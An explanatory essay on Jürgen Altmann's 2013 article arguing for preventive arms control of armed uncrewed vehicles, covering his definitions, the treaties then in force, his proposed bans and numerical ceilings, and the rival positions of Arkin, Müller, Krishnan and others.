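# Jürgen Altmann's 2013 case for preventive arms control of armed robots

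## The article, its terms and the rules that existed in 2013

"Arms control for armed uninhabited vehicles: an ethical issue" is a 2013 article by the German physicist and peace researcher Jürgen Altmann in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. It concerns drones and other armed machines that carry no crew. Altmann argues that these machines endanger peace as well as the people caught up in war, and that states should limit them by treaty before they spread. He preferred a ban on all new types but did not expect one soon, so he also worked out a fallback that would ban machines that choose their own targets and cap the numbers of most of the others.

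The subtitle needs explaining because arms control is usually considered a matter for diplomats. By 2013 philosophers, lawyers and roboticists had written a fair amount about military robots, and most of it dealt with conduct in war, such as whether a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian or who would answer for its mistakes. Those questions belong to international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in armed conflict, which obliges fighters to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Altmann took them up too, but he also asked whether the machines make war more likely to start in the first place. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and he takes that prohibition as a moral starting point alongside humanitarian law. If preparing for war can make war more likely, then what states build in peacetime is open to moral judgement, even if nobody ever misuses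 it.

Altmann uses the security dilemma to connect moral judgement to treaties. No higher authority protects states, so each keeps armed forces for its own safety. Its neighbours see those forces as a threat and arm themselves too, which leaves everyone less safe. A state that limits its weapons alone, for moral reasons, may leave itself exposed. Altmann concludes that moral demands on armament usually need legally binding agreements, mostly with verification, a way for the parties to check that the others comply.

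### Preventive arms control

In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, an interview from around 2010, Altmann, of the Technical University of Dortmund, describes 25 years of physics-based disarmament research, including work on automatic sensors for monitoring peace agreements and assessments of new military technologies. A study of military microsystems in 2000 and 2001 led him to very small robots. Work on nanotechnology led him to uncrewed vehicles of every size, and in 2009 he won funding for a project on armed ones.

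His method throughout was preventive arms control, which means limiting or banning a military technology before armed forces deploy it widely. The limits often cover development and testing as well. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) traces the idea to the Cold War, when the hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the multiple warhead each made the military situation more dangerous, and the two sides found it very hard to agree on reductions afterward. The procedure has four steps. Researchers first work out what a technology will be able to do, and then how armed forces would use it. They then assess both against a list of criteria, and finally devise possible limits and ways to verify them.

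The criteria fall into three groups: damage to existing treaties and to humanitarian law; harm to people, society or the environment, including in peacetime; and arms races, the spread of weapons, and stability. The 2013 article relies heavily on the third group. Crisis stability is a military situation in which neither side gains by striking first or reacting in haste. When each side fears that the other could cripple it in a surprise attack, both have a motive to shoot first, and a false alarm can start a war.

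Earlier treaties offered precedents for preventive arms control. The nuclear test-ban treaties stopped tests of weapons that nobody had yet built, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid development as well as use. In a London talk summarised in British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), Altmann also pointed to preventive elements in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a US-Soviet limit on missile defences.

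The 2005 report had already recommended a ban on armed autonomous systems or, failing that, a human decision on weapon release, as well as a general ban on mobile devices smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres. Altmann included both in his 2013 proposals, so the article was more an older recommendation with the treaty law worked out than a reaction to the drone controversies of its day. He thought other writers had left out how existing agreements already applied to these machines and where they failed to.

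### Four definitions

A treaty can only limit what it can define, and Altmann builds his definitions up from the most general term:

- A *vehicle* is an at least partly artificial object that can move, on land, at sea, in the air or in outer space, and can carry something.
- An *uncrewed vehicle* is a vehicle with no human operator on board. Altmann's word is "uninhabited", which he preferred to the Pentagon's "unmanned" for the sake of gender neutrality.
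- An uncrewed vehicle is *armed* if it carries a weapon or acts as one, a weapon being a device for physical damage or bodily harm.
- An armed uncrewed vehicle is *autonomous* if it can select targets and attack them without human decision or participation, apart from a general authorisation.

Altmann contrasts autonomous systems with remotely controlled ones, in which a human at a distance decides on every weapon release. All the armed drones then in service were remotely controlled, and as far as Altmann could tell, only the United States, Britain, Israel and Iran had deployed any.

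The words "or acts as one" bring in machines that destroy a target by crashing into it, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes. The rival definition, from the US Department of Defense's planning document *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, explicitly excludes both, along with ballistic missiles, artillery shells, mines, satellites and unattended sensors. Altmann agreed with some of these exclusions, because a shell that cannot change course is hardly a vehicle and a mine does not move. But he could see no principled line between a cruise missile and an expendable drone that takes off from a launch rail, or between a torpedo and some of the newer undersea vehicles. Under a treaty with the Pentagon's definition, a state could build nearly the same machine and call it a missile. Altmann's broader definition also covers many ordinary weapons that no government would give up, so he has to write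 exceptions for them later.

The word "vehicle" also excludes armed robots fixed in place, such as those already standing at the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Altmann left them out of his scheme because he judged the problems they cause to be much smaller. That makes sense if the worry is surprise attack, since a fixed gun cannot cross a border, but less sense if the worry is a machine deciding to kill someone, which a fixed gun can do as well as a mobile one. He left the matter to further research. He also acknowledged other grey areas, including how much electronics an insect would need implanted before it counted as a vehicle.

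Altmann's definition of an autonomous weapon is nearly the same as the one in the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which came out while he was finishing the article. The directive is more explicit that a weapon that picks its own targets still counts as autonomous when a human supervises it and can stop it.

### Allies and events, 2009 to 2013

Robert Sparrow, of Monash University in Australia, had already made a philosophical case for arms control similar to Altmann's in *Predators or Plowshares* (2009). He feared that robotic weapons would make it politically easier to go to war, and that armed drones loitering just outside a rival's airspace would leave that rival almost no time to judge whether an attack had begun. He wanted limits on their range and mission length. He also complained that most ethical writing on the subject only called for more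 ethical debate, and wondered whether the writers were willing to act on their convictions.

In September 2009 Altmann, Sparrow, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. In its *Mission Statement* (2009), ICRAC asks states to discuss five topics. The first is the danger that armed robots will lower the threshold of armed conflict. The others are the prohibition of autonomous weapons, limits on the range, weapons and deployment of remotely controlled systems, a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robotic weapons in space.

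A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority adopted a longer statement and 21 participants signed it. The signatories wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons but only to restrict remotely controlled ones, by number, range, payload, endurance and minimum size. Altmann helped draft the text, although he favoured a total ban. ICRAC records that the invited experts disagreed about the wording, the underlying ethics and the political strategy.

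Governments had paid little attention until November 2012. On the 19th of that month, Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a report written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, and called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. It argued mainly from the law of war that the machines could not distinguish soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain, and that nobody could be held to account for what they did. The announcement gave only one sentence to the possibility that robots would make going to war easier.

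The Pentagon issued its directive two days later. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) calls it the first policy announcement by any country on such weapons. The directive required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most lethal autonomous weapons needed approval from two under secretaries and the country's top military officer before formal development, and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defended bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack were exempt, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive nearly all the conditions in cases of urgent military need. The directive was an internal approval procedure and bound no other country.

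On 23 April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British Parliament to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and ICRAC had both helped to set it up. This was now the most prominent public demand, and it was narrower than Altmann's because it left out the remotely controlled drones that were already killing people in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) insist in *Armed military robots*, the editorial of the special issue in which Altmann's article appeared, that the concerns about peace and stability apply to those drones as well. The editorial also praises the comprehensiveness of Altmann's article. That praise is not independent, since the four founders of ICRAC, including Altmann, edited the issue, though three anonymous reviewers had also read the article.

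### What the existing rules covered

Much of the article lists rules already in force. ICRAC opened its announcement of the article by pointing out that existing law already applied to armed uncrewed vehicles. The main instruments stood as follows in 2013.

| Instrument | Whom it covered | Effect on armed uncrewed vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions (1972, 1993) | Nearly all states | No biological or chemical weapons on board, and no dispensers for them |
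| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Its member states | No weapons of mass destruction on space objects; other space weapons allowed |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | United States and Russia | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| New START (2010) | United States and Russia | New types of nuclear carrier allowed after notice and exhibition |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty (1990) | NATO and former Warsaw Pact states, from the Atlantic to the Urals | Caps on five classes of weapon, with or without crew |
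| Missile Technology Control Regime | 34 states, not legally binding | Restraint in exporting larger and longer-range drones |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 40 states, not legally binding | Restraint in exporting military drones and some undersea vehicles |
| Vienna Document (1999, reissued 2011) | Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, not legally binding | Yearly exchange of data on major weapons and deployment plans |
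| UN Register of Conventional Arms | States that choose to report | Reports on arms transfers and holdings |

Altmann relies most on the CFE Treaty, which caps battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its negotiators foresaw uncrewed combat vehicles and worded the definitions to apply with or without a crew. For instance, the treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and does not mention a driver. In its roadmap, the Department of Defense similarly accepts that unmanned systems may meet the CFE definitions, subject to legal review.

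The same definitions give odd results for small machines. Those for land vehicles set a minimum weight, so the caps don't cover a two-tonne robot with a machine gun, and a state could field any number of them. The definition of combat aircraft has no minimum weight. Read literally, it counts a tiny armed drone the same as a fighter jet, so a state at its ceiling would have to scrap a jet for every such drone it bought. Altmann doubted that governments would accept that reading. The treaty was already weak, because Russia had suspended its participation in 2007 and nobody had updated the list of weapon types since 1997.

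The nuclear treaties did less to limit armed drones. New START would not have stopped either side from replacing its bombers with uncrewed ones, an idea then under discussion in the United States. Altmann expected that a country introducing intermediate-range nuclear drones would say they were not cruise missiles and so fell outside the INF Treaty. The US Department of Defense had made a similar distinction in 2007, when it held that an aircraft that takes off without launching equipment and is built to return from its mission is not a ground-launched cruise missile. Altmann describes the INF Treaty as a ban on nuclear missiles, but it applied regardless of warhead, so conventionally armed drones raised the same question.

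The Missile Technology Control Regime restricted drone exports according to range and payload. Its members were to export drones that could carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres only in rare cases. For drones with that range but a smaller payload, they needed only to weigh the risk of misuse. The Pentagon's roadmap lists the payload of the Predator, the best-known armed drone of the time, as 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms), well below the stricter threshold. China, Israel, India, Iran and Pakistan were not members, although China and Israel had said they would follow the rules.

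Reporting was patchy. Britain told the UN register that it had imported two Reaper drones from the United States in 2007 and listed them as combat aircraft, while the United States reported no such export. Neither country had declared its Predators or Reapers under the CFE Treaty, and neither had to, because the aircraft were flying in the Middle East, not Europe.

The first large gap Altmann found was geographic. No treaty like the CFE Treaty existed outside Europe, so states in the Middle East or South Asia could deploy any number of armed uncrewed vehicles. At sea there were no limits anywhere, including Europe. The export regimes, which Altmann had already called one-sided in his interview, restricted sales to outsiders but left the exporting states free to arm themselves and their allies.

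## Altmann's case: the dangers he saw and the limits he proposed

In 2012 Germany was debating whether to buy armed drones, and its defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, argued that they did not differ ethically from fighter jets. He said what mattered was the human who released the bomb, not whether that person sat in a cockpit or in front of a monitor. Altmann answered him in *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* by Brzoska and Altmann (2013), a booklet of papers from an evening event for German parliamentarians. Altmann asked whether removing the crew makes a difference to peace, the laws of war, human rights or safety at home.

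Altmann's criteria for preventive arms control fall into three groups: arms control and law; stability; and people, environment and society. *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2017) splits these groups into nine criteria, which also cover usefulness for weapons of mass destruction and danger to political systems and infrastructure. In the 2013 article, he finds dangers in every group, though he supports some of them much better than others.

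### Treaties and the laws of war

Armed robots threaten arms-control treaties mostly because they are hard to classify. Treaties count weapons by type, so governments could dispute which rules apply to a machine that fits no type. A nuclear-armed drone, for example, could fall under neither the New START rules for bombers nor those for cruise missiles. Altmann had the same worry about hypervelocity missiles and transatmospheric vehicles, which travel through both air and space. Both would fly aerodynamically for much of their path, unlike the ballistic missiles that New START counts. Countries outside a treaty could also undermine it. Altmann doubted that the United States and Russia would keep their own INF ban for long if a third country fielded intermediate-range nuclear drones. A satellite that can dock with others to repair them can also disable them, which would complicate any ban on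 space weapons.

Altmann concedes several points on humanitarian law to supporters of armed drones. Operators can direct a drone's weapons better than artillery or aerial bombs, and they can react at once when the scene changes. A slow drone can also watch a target for longer before anyone fires. Altmann qualifies the common complaint that operators kill from an office through something like a computer game. He writes that distance may make shooting easier, but that a jet pilot is also far from the target, and a drone operator looks at the results for much longer.

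He contrasts this with the record of American strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, which often killed civilians. An operator watching video from far away cannot identify a person or reliably recognise a weapon. Soldiers on the ground can check identities, search for weapons and make arrests, whereas an aircraft can only attack. That last point is fair, but it applies equally to piloted aircraft, as Altmann acknowledges.

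In 2010, an interviewer asked Altmann whether drones might have reduced the civilian deaths from a NATO air strike on two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan, the year before. He thought they probably would not have. According to media accounts, the commander had knowingly chosen to bomb the trucks and the people around them, although the pilots had offered several times to fly over first and scare the people away.

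His better reply is that drones can watch for so long only while the other side has no drones of its own and no means of shooting them down. Well-matched opponents would jam each other's links, and their aircraft would have to fly fast and leave quickly. Precise weapons would still be of some use in such a war, but long observation before a strike would mostly disappear.

Autonomous attack raised a further legal problem because Altmann thought humanitarian law required the judgement of a capable human commander. In 2010 he expected machines to fall short of that standard for another one or two decades, given the slow progress of artificial intelligence over the previous fifty years and the RoboCup project's target of beating the human football world champions by mid-century. Artificial intelligence has since advanced much faster than he assumed, so his estimate now carries little weight.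 He conceded that if robots one day consistently outperformed humans, one could argue that the law and ethics of war required replacing the humans. But he thought such machines might threaten humanity's existence, in which case a general ban on developing them could be rational.

### Two fleets at close range

The first danger to stability that Altmann discusses is surprise attack. Some drones could fly deep into another country unnoticed and strike precisely, perhaps at its leaders. Governments would also send drones on riskier missions because nobody on board could die. His example is Pakistan, which tolerated American drones in its airspace. He found it hard to imagine the country tolerating crewed American combat aircraft there.

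His central scenario needs no government that wants a war. Combining the article with the fuller account in Brzoska and Altmann, it runs as follows:

1. Two hostile states are in a crisis. Each has a fleet of armed drones, and the fleets watch each other at close range, along a border or in international airspace.
2. A coordinated first strike could destroy much of the opposing fleet, so the side that waits may lose its means of answering.
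3. Remote control costs time. A communication delay of a few seconds could mean that a drone is gone before it has fired its own missiles. Both sides therefore have a reason to program an automatic response.
4. Something ambiguous happens, such as a sensor fault or a sudden turn. One fleet's software classifies it as an attack and opens fire.
5. The other fleet now detects real shots and returns them. The two systems go on reacting to each other, and nobody can predict how, because each side built its own separately.

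This scenario is a thought experiment, and Altmann offers no simulation, war game or incident to show how likely it is. Two squadrons of crewed fighters at close range would also gain from shooting first, so the missing crew makes its main difference at the third step. A pilot on the spot, unlike a distant operator, can judge the situation without a radio delay. The scenario therefore counts most heavily against autonomous attack, and against remotely controlled drones mainly because they create pressure to automate.

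Altmann thought the pressure toward autonomy was strong and came only partly from the need for speed. Armed forces also wanted one soldier to supervise several vehicles, swarms too large to steer vehicle by vehicle, and drones that keep fighting when an enemy jams the link. The German paper cites an argument that, once remotely controlled weapons are widespread, nobody will be able to stop the move to autonomy. If that is right, a ban on autonomous attack alone would be hard to sustain, which is a good reason to prefer the wider ban. Altmann and Sauer later addressed autonomous weapons separately in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

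The worst instability would involve nuclear weapons. If swarms of small, accurate drones could threaten a country's nuclear forces, or small satellites could destroy its early-warning satellites, its leaders might feel pressure to launch their nuclear weapons while they still could. Altmann also warns of microrobots that could hide inside an opponent's equipment and disrupt its electronics, but he expects those further in the future.

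He had firmer evidence for the arms race and the spread of the technology. By 2012 more than 75 countries owned uncrewed aircraft and more than 50 were making or developing them, though most of these aircraft were for reconnaissance. Late that year China presented the Wing Loong, an armed drone much like the American Predator, and advertised it as available immediately. A Chinese manufacturer had already said it wanted to fill the gap left by America's reluctance to export attack drones.

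### Small machines in the wrong hands

Altmann lists the environment among his criteria but names no environmental harm from armed uncrewed vehicles. In this group of criteria, he worries mainly about criminals and terrorists, who could use a small drone to kill a chosen person or spread a biological agent. Although terrorists do not sign treaties, he expects limits among states to help, because terrorists have little money, few engineers and few test sites, so their most sophisticated weapons would have to come from state programmes. He compares very small armed drones with portable anti-aircraft missiles, which are 1 to 1.5 metres long and which governments have had to make elaborate efforts to recover.

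Altmann (2013), in *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security*, partly undercuts this argument. He expected 3-D printers and other cheap equipment to let small groups make their own weapons, with software as the main remaining obstacle. As more groups do so, a treaty among states can keep fewer weapons from them.

### The ban he preferred

Altmann concluded that the best option was to prohibit all new armed uncrewed vehicles from the start. Unarmed ones for reconnaissance or communication would remain legal. His definition of a vehicle was so broad that he had to exempt existing cruise missiles and ballistic missiles with pre-programmed targets. Ideally, he wanted these eliminated too, but he did not want to delay an urgent treaty by negotiating over existing arsenals.

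He also exempted some guided weapons that fire automatically or search for a target, mainly torpedoes and systems that defend ships or shoot down aircraft. To qualify, a weapon must have existed in 2000, its target must be easy to recognise, and a human must be technically unable or too slow to intervene. The date is meant to stop governments from presenting new autonomous weapons as old defensive ones. He does not say how much a state could modernise a weapon from 2000 before it counted as new, and negotiators would surely have disputed that.

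Inspectors could check the ban on site. They would look for bomb bays and under-wing weapon mountings on aircraft, and for machine guns on land vehicles and boats. At test and training grounds they would confirm that nobody was practising weapons release. In an ICRAC working paper (2018), Mark Gubrud and Altmann add that most uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from crewed ones.

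For most countries the ban would have been entirely preventive. Only the four states that already had armed drones in service would have had to scrap any.

### The fallback

If states refused the full ban, Altmann wanted them to prohibit the most dangerous kinds and limit the rest.

| Measure | Exceptions and limits | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human decision for every weapon release, as a rule of humanitarian law | Existing automatic defences, on the terms above | Machines cannot yet apply the law, and perhaps should never decide to kill |
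| Ban on space weapons | Docking satellites stay legal, under traffic rules and with more openness | Most space weapons would be uncrewed anyway |
| Ban on new kinds of uncrewed nuclear carrier, including bombers | Existing missiles stay until disarmament reduces them | New carriers would undermine nuclear treaties |
| Ban on armed transatmospheric vehicles | None | Very short flight times, possibly with a nuclear weapon |
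| Ban on uncrewed vehicles smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres, armed or not, military or civilian | A few civilian uses, such as exploring collapsed buildings | Terrorism, and easy conversion of unarmed types |
| Numerical ceilings on other remotely controlled armed vehicles | By type and mass | Arms races and surprise attack |
| Wider export controls and exchanges of military data | More types of uncrewed vehicle, more regions | Less spread and less exaggerated fear |

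The rule on human decisions would apply everywhere, including in space, and would cover nuclear weapons. Altmann thought existing humanitarian law already ruled out autonomous attack in principle, but he did not trust armed forces to wait until machines could comply with it. An explicit rule would have military drawbacks, since one soldier could no longer direct many attacking vehicles at once and reactions would be slower. In the 2010 interview he also wanted remotely controlled weapons to destroy themselves if they lost contact, which would remove one excuse for letting them keep attacking without human control.

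The ban on small vehicles would affect civilian life much more. It would cover the Nano Hummingbird, a 19-gram American aircraft shown in Altmann's slides, which has a wingspan of 16 centimetres, a video camera and no weapon. It would also cover many hobby drones and, if read strictly, radio-controlled toy cars, since his definition includes any artificial object that moves and can carry something. Because he puts the size limit somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, it is unclear whether the ban would cover a large part of the toy and hobby market.

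Altmann favoured a ban over a numerical limit because a limit would be harder to verify. He gave the example of allowing the United States, Russia and China 15,000 armed robots each, all between 2 and 20 centimetres long. Inspectors would need access to any building in the country and would still find the number "extremely difficult to check". Under a ban, they would not have to count, because a single prohibited robot would be a violation. Still, governments seem less likely to accept this than any of his other proposals.

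### Ceilings for the rest

Altmann modelled his limits on the vehicles that would remain legal on the CFE Treaty. Its preamble includes the aim of eliminating "the capability for launching surprise attack", which is also his main concern about drones. The parties revised the treaty in 1999, but the revised version never entered into force. Its national ceilings, published by the OSCE, give an idea of the numbers he had in mind. The American ceilings cover only forces in Europe.

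| State | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 1,226 | 3,700 | 800 | 374 |
| Germany | 3,444 | 3,281 | 765 | 280 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 11,280 | 3,416 | 855 |
| United Kingdom | 843 | 3,017 | 855 | 350 |
| United States | 1,812 | 3,037 | 784 | 396 |

In Europe, Altmann wanted states to revive the CFE Treaty and count armed uncrewed vehicles under it. They would add categories for land vehicles too light for the old definitions, at least those with a cannon and perhaps those with a heavy machine gun. The treaty has not recovered, and Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, asks only whether it could still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. Elsewhere, Altmann thought full regional treaties on conventional forces would take too long, so he proposed limits on uncrewed vehicles only. Ideally these would be much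 lower than the figures above, so that crewed and uncrewed aircraft together stayed within the same range.

Altmann proposed separate ceilings for small drones, because no government would give up a jet for each one. Combat aircraft usually weigh 10 to 20 tonnes empty and attack helicopters 1 to 8 tonnes. He suggested dividing uncrewed aircraft into classes at 100 and 1,000 kilograms of empty mass, and helicopters at 50 and 500 kilograms. Land vehicles could have the same thresholds as aircraft. The ceilings for the light classes should be no more than a few times those for the normal class, since large numbers of small machines could also enable a surprise attack.

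Suppose Germany already has the 765 combat aircraft allowed in the table and wants 1,000 armed drones of 20 kilograms each. Without the classes, on a literal reading of the CFE Treaty, it would have to scrap one jet for each drone. Even if it scrapped every jet, it could have only 765 drones, 235 fewer than it wanted.

With mass classes, the drones would count against a separate ceiling for aircraft under 100 kilograms, and Germany could keep its jets. Whether it could have all 1,000 drones depends on numbers that Altmann left open. If "a few times" means three and the ceiling for full-sized uncrewed aircraft were also 765, the limit for the light class would be 2,295 and the whole order would be legal. If negotiators followed his advice and chose a much lower ceiling, say 200, the limit for the light class would be 600 and Germany would have to give up 400 of the drones.

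The mass classes make the treaty easier to accept, but mass only roughly indicates danger. The American Switchblade, a small guided missile, weighs 2.5 kilograms with its launcher and bag but would count the same as a 95-kilogram drone. Limits on payload, range and endurance would reflect the threat better, and Altmann thought they might become necessary. He started with mass because it is easier to define and an inspector can check it with a portable scale.

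Most of the other checks would also follow the CFE Treaty. States would declare their types and numbers at each site, and inspectors would visit those sites, testing grounds and places with similar unarmed vehicles. The 1999 rules let inspectors use tools such as binoculars, cameras and tape measures. Altmann added the scales and, once very small robots arrived, magnifying equipment and short-notice inspections of civilian sites. He judged that on-site inspection could verify the full ban, the ban on small vehicles and the ceilings, but not the ban on autonomous attack. For that ban, he proposed checks after the fact.

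Altmann wanted limits on aircraft first, because they were the most advanced and threatening. The American budget for 2011 to 2015 gave the most to uncrewed aircraft, an average of $6.2 billion a year, compared with $1 billion for land vehicles and $0.1 billion for vessels. Armed land vehicles would follow some years later. At sea, the uncrewed surface craft of the time were mostly motorboats under 15 metres with light weapons, and informal restraint seemed enough. Undersea vehicles could become a serious threat to ships and submarines, but he thought states would limit them only as part of a wider naval agreement, which would take a long time.

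### Why he did not expect the full ban

Altmann wrote that a complete ban was "not realistic for the time being". The United States, Britain and Israel relied on drone strikes and planned to continue them. As long as they did, he expected Russia, China and the other European members of NATO to keep the option open. In January 2013 the German press reported that the government had decided to buy armed drones.

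Altmann saw some hope in the planned withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan in 2014, after which the United States and Britain would no longer need drones to protect their soldiers there. The two governments might then carefully consider their own security and conclude that a ban served them better. He expected this change to take a long time and perhaps to require a catastrophic attack.

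## Rival positions, and whether armed uncrewed vehicles make war likelier

### Trusting the law of war

Altmann's most direct opponents hoped that autonomous weapons would make war more humane. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, worked on robots that would follow humanitarian law and behave better than human soldiers. A machine feels no fear or anger, and because it has no instinct to save itself, it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed and listed several "daunting problems remaining".

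If engineers can build such machines, the law may need no new ban. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman took this view in 2013, and the philosopher Vincent Müller developed it at length in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). The law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Müller would add binding technical standards, like those for bridges or medicines. The manufacturer would be responsible for a robot that didn't meet them, and the soldier for using a robot where it was not designed to work. Occasionally nobody would be to blame, as when an exceptional flood destroys a properly built bridge. Müller finds that tolerable if it is rare, and he expects the robots' digital records to make war crimes easier to prove.

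Marchant and colleagues (2011), a group of American researchers that included Arkin, also expected autonomous weapons to arrive. They offered softer options, such as codes of conduct, information exchanges, and a framework convention to which states could add protocols later. Altmann objected that they had borrowed many of these measures from civilian technology, whereas military restraint conflicts with the aim of winning and requires states to check on each other while keeping their own secrets.

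Altmann replied to Arkin that armed forces would not wait until machines could obey the law. That reply has weakened as the machines have improved, but his argument about the outbreak of war does not depend on the machines' limitations. A robot that fired only at enemy drones could start a war without breaking any rule that protects civilians.

Müller concedes that autonomous weapons make war more likely in the short run, because the side that has them risks fewer soldiers. But he thinks the same is true of any weapon that works at a distance, including remotely controlled drones, and that the risk falls again once the other side catches up. The overall effect then depends on whether wars become less terrible faster than they become more frequent. For example, weapons that cut the suffering in an average war by 30 percent would still do more harm than good if they made war over 43 percent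 more likely, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Müller himself gives no figures and judges only that the balance is probably favourable.

Altmann could accept the comparison with remotely controlled drones, which is why he wanted to limit both. Müller expects the danger to pass once the other side also has autonomous weapons, but Altmann and Sauer expect it to begin then, because they hold that runaway escalation needs two sides with such weapons. Both views could be right, because Müller is thinking of governments that choose war, while Altmann and Sauer are thinking mostly of wars that start unintentionally.

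### Krishnan's restrictions

In *Killer Robots* (2009), Armin Krishnan thought states would not agree to a ban on autonomous weapons and could not verify one. He proposed five restrictions instead.

| Krishnan's restriction | Altmann's response |
| --- | --- |
| The weapon may attack only inside a "kill-box", an area that reconnaissance has shown to contain only military targets | Somebody must keep watching the box, since refugees may approach a target after the check |
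| No use among civilians | A force must first make sure that the area is clear, which costs much of the military advantage |
| Limited firepower and range | No specific objection |
| A safety switch that disables the weapon after a set time or a permanent loss of contact | No specific objection |
| No software that evolves or learns by itself | Hard to define, and inspectors would need access to the software inside each vehicle |

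Altmann agreed that these limits would be better than nothing if states could not prevent autonomous weapons altogether. But he argued persuasively that if a person has to watch live video of the kill-box anyway, that person might as well decide on each shot.

The kill-box also does little to improve stability. Müller gives the example of a commander who releases an autonomous aircraft over ocean where only the enemy's navy is likely to be. No civilians are at risk there, so there are few legal objections. But Altmann's scenario of two fleets in a crisis is also set in an area that contains only two hostile forces.

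Krishnan's position was closer to Altmann's than it appears in the table. A year after his book came out, he signed the Berlin statement, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### A declaration by the US president

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, writing in the same special issue as Altmann, shared his view that machines should never decide to use lethal force. But they expected a treaty to fail over the definition of autonomy and over verification, so they proposed starting with the United States. As Altmann and colleagues summarise the proposal, the US president would issue an executive order limiting when American autonomous weapons could initiate lethal action. If other countries followed, such weapons might become illegal under humanitarian law without a treaty. Wallach and Allen admitted that the plan centred on the United States and might not stop anyone from developing the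 weapons.

A later war game gives some support to unilateral restraint. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on an exercise by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed systems. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused them, or agreed and then broke them. However, those protocols were meant to prevent collisions and accidents, and a state gives up much less by following them unilaterally than by forgoing a faster weapon.

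Altmann answers with the security dilemma, in which a state that holds back alone may feel exposed. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except against things that move faster than humans can react. Work added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. An executive order would face the same pressure, and any later president could withdraw it.

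### Banning autonomous attack alone

The campaign against "killer robots" wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons only. Its humanitarian focus goes back to February 2012, when Human Rights Watch, according to Altmann and colleagues, approached ICRAC to discuss how autonomous weapons related to the law of war. Another early participant was Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

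Those bans are the best argument for the campaign's approach. Altmann observed that they overcame military interests mainly because of the civilian victims. He thought drone strikes killed markedly fewer civilians, though not an insignificant number, so an appeal based on civilian victims would be weaker against remotely controlled drones. A narrower treaty also leaves alone weapons that powerful states already rely on. The campaign's moral objection, that no algorithm should decide to kill a person, would still apply even if the algorithm made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

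Altmann replies that remotely controlled drones also make surprise attacks and arms races more likely, and create the pressure to automate. By 2017, however, he was giving priority to the narrower demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, which he and Sauer call for on grounds of stability as well as law and ethics.

Müller and the campaign disagree, but both argue mainly about what the machines would do to people during a war. If engineers proved that a robot obeyed the law better than soldiers do, Müller would have answered much of the campaign's legal case, but he would still have to show that the robot did not make war more likely.

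### War at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer start with the arms race. Autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal, and much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. The price of laser sensors for self-driving cars, for example, had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They count ten countries with armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001, and think any country able to develop such drones could give them some autonomy. These points also matter for Müller's argument, because he accepts that the consequences would be bad if the weapons became cheap and easy to obtain.

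Swarms give states another reason to strike first. In 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated 103 very small drones that flew in formation and made decisions collectively. Swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk, and are hard to defend against because they can attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features is radically new by itself, but they think the combination strongly favours whoever attacks first. Altmann had already warned that swarms could threaten nuclear forces. In their 2017 article, he and Sauer add that the possibility alone would make nuclear powers more nervous of each other, even if no government trusted such an attack to work.

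Their account of accidental war depends on speed. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because of a training tape. Each time, people were able to check and find the mistake because even a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Two swarms at close range would leave people no time to check.

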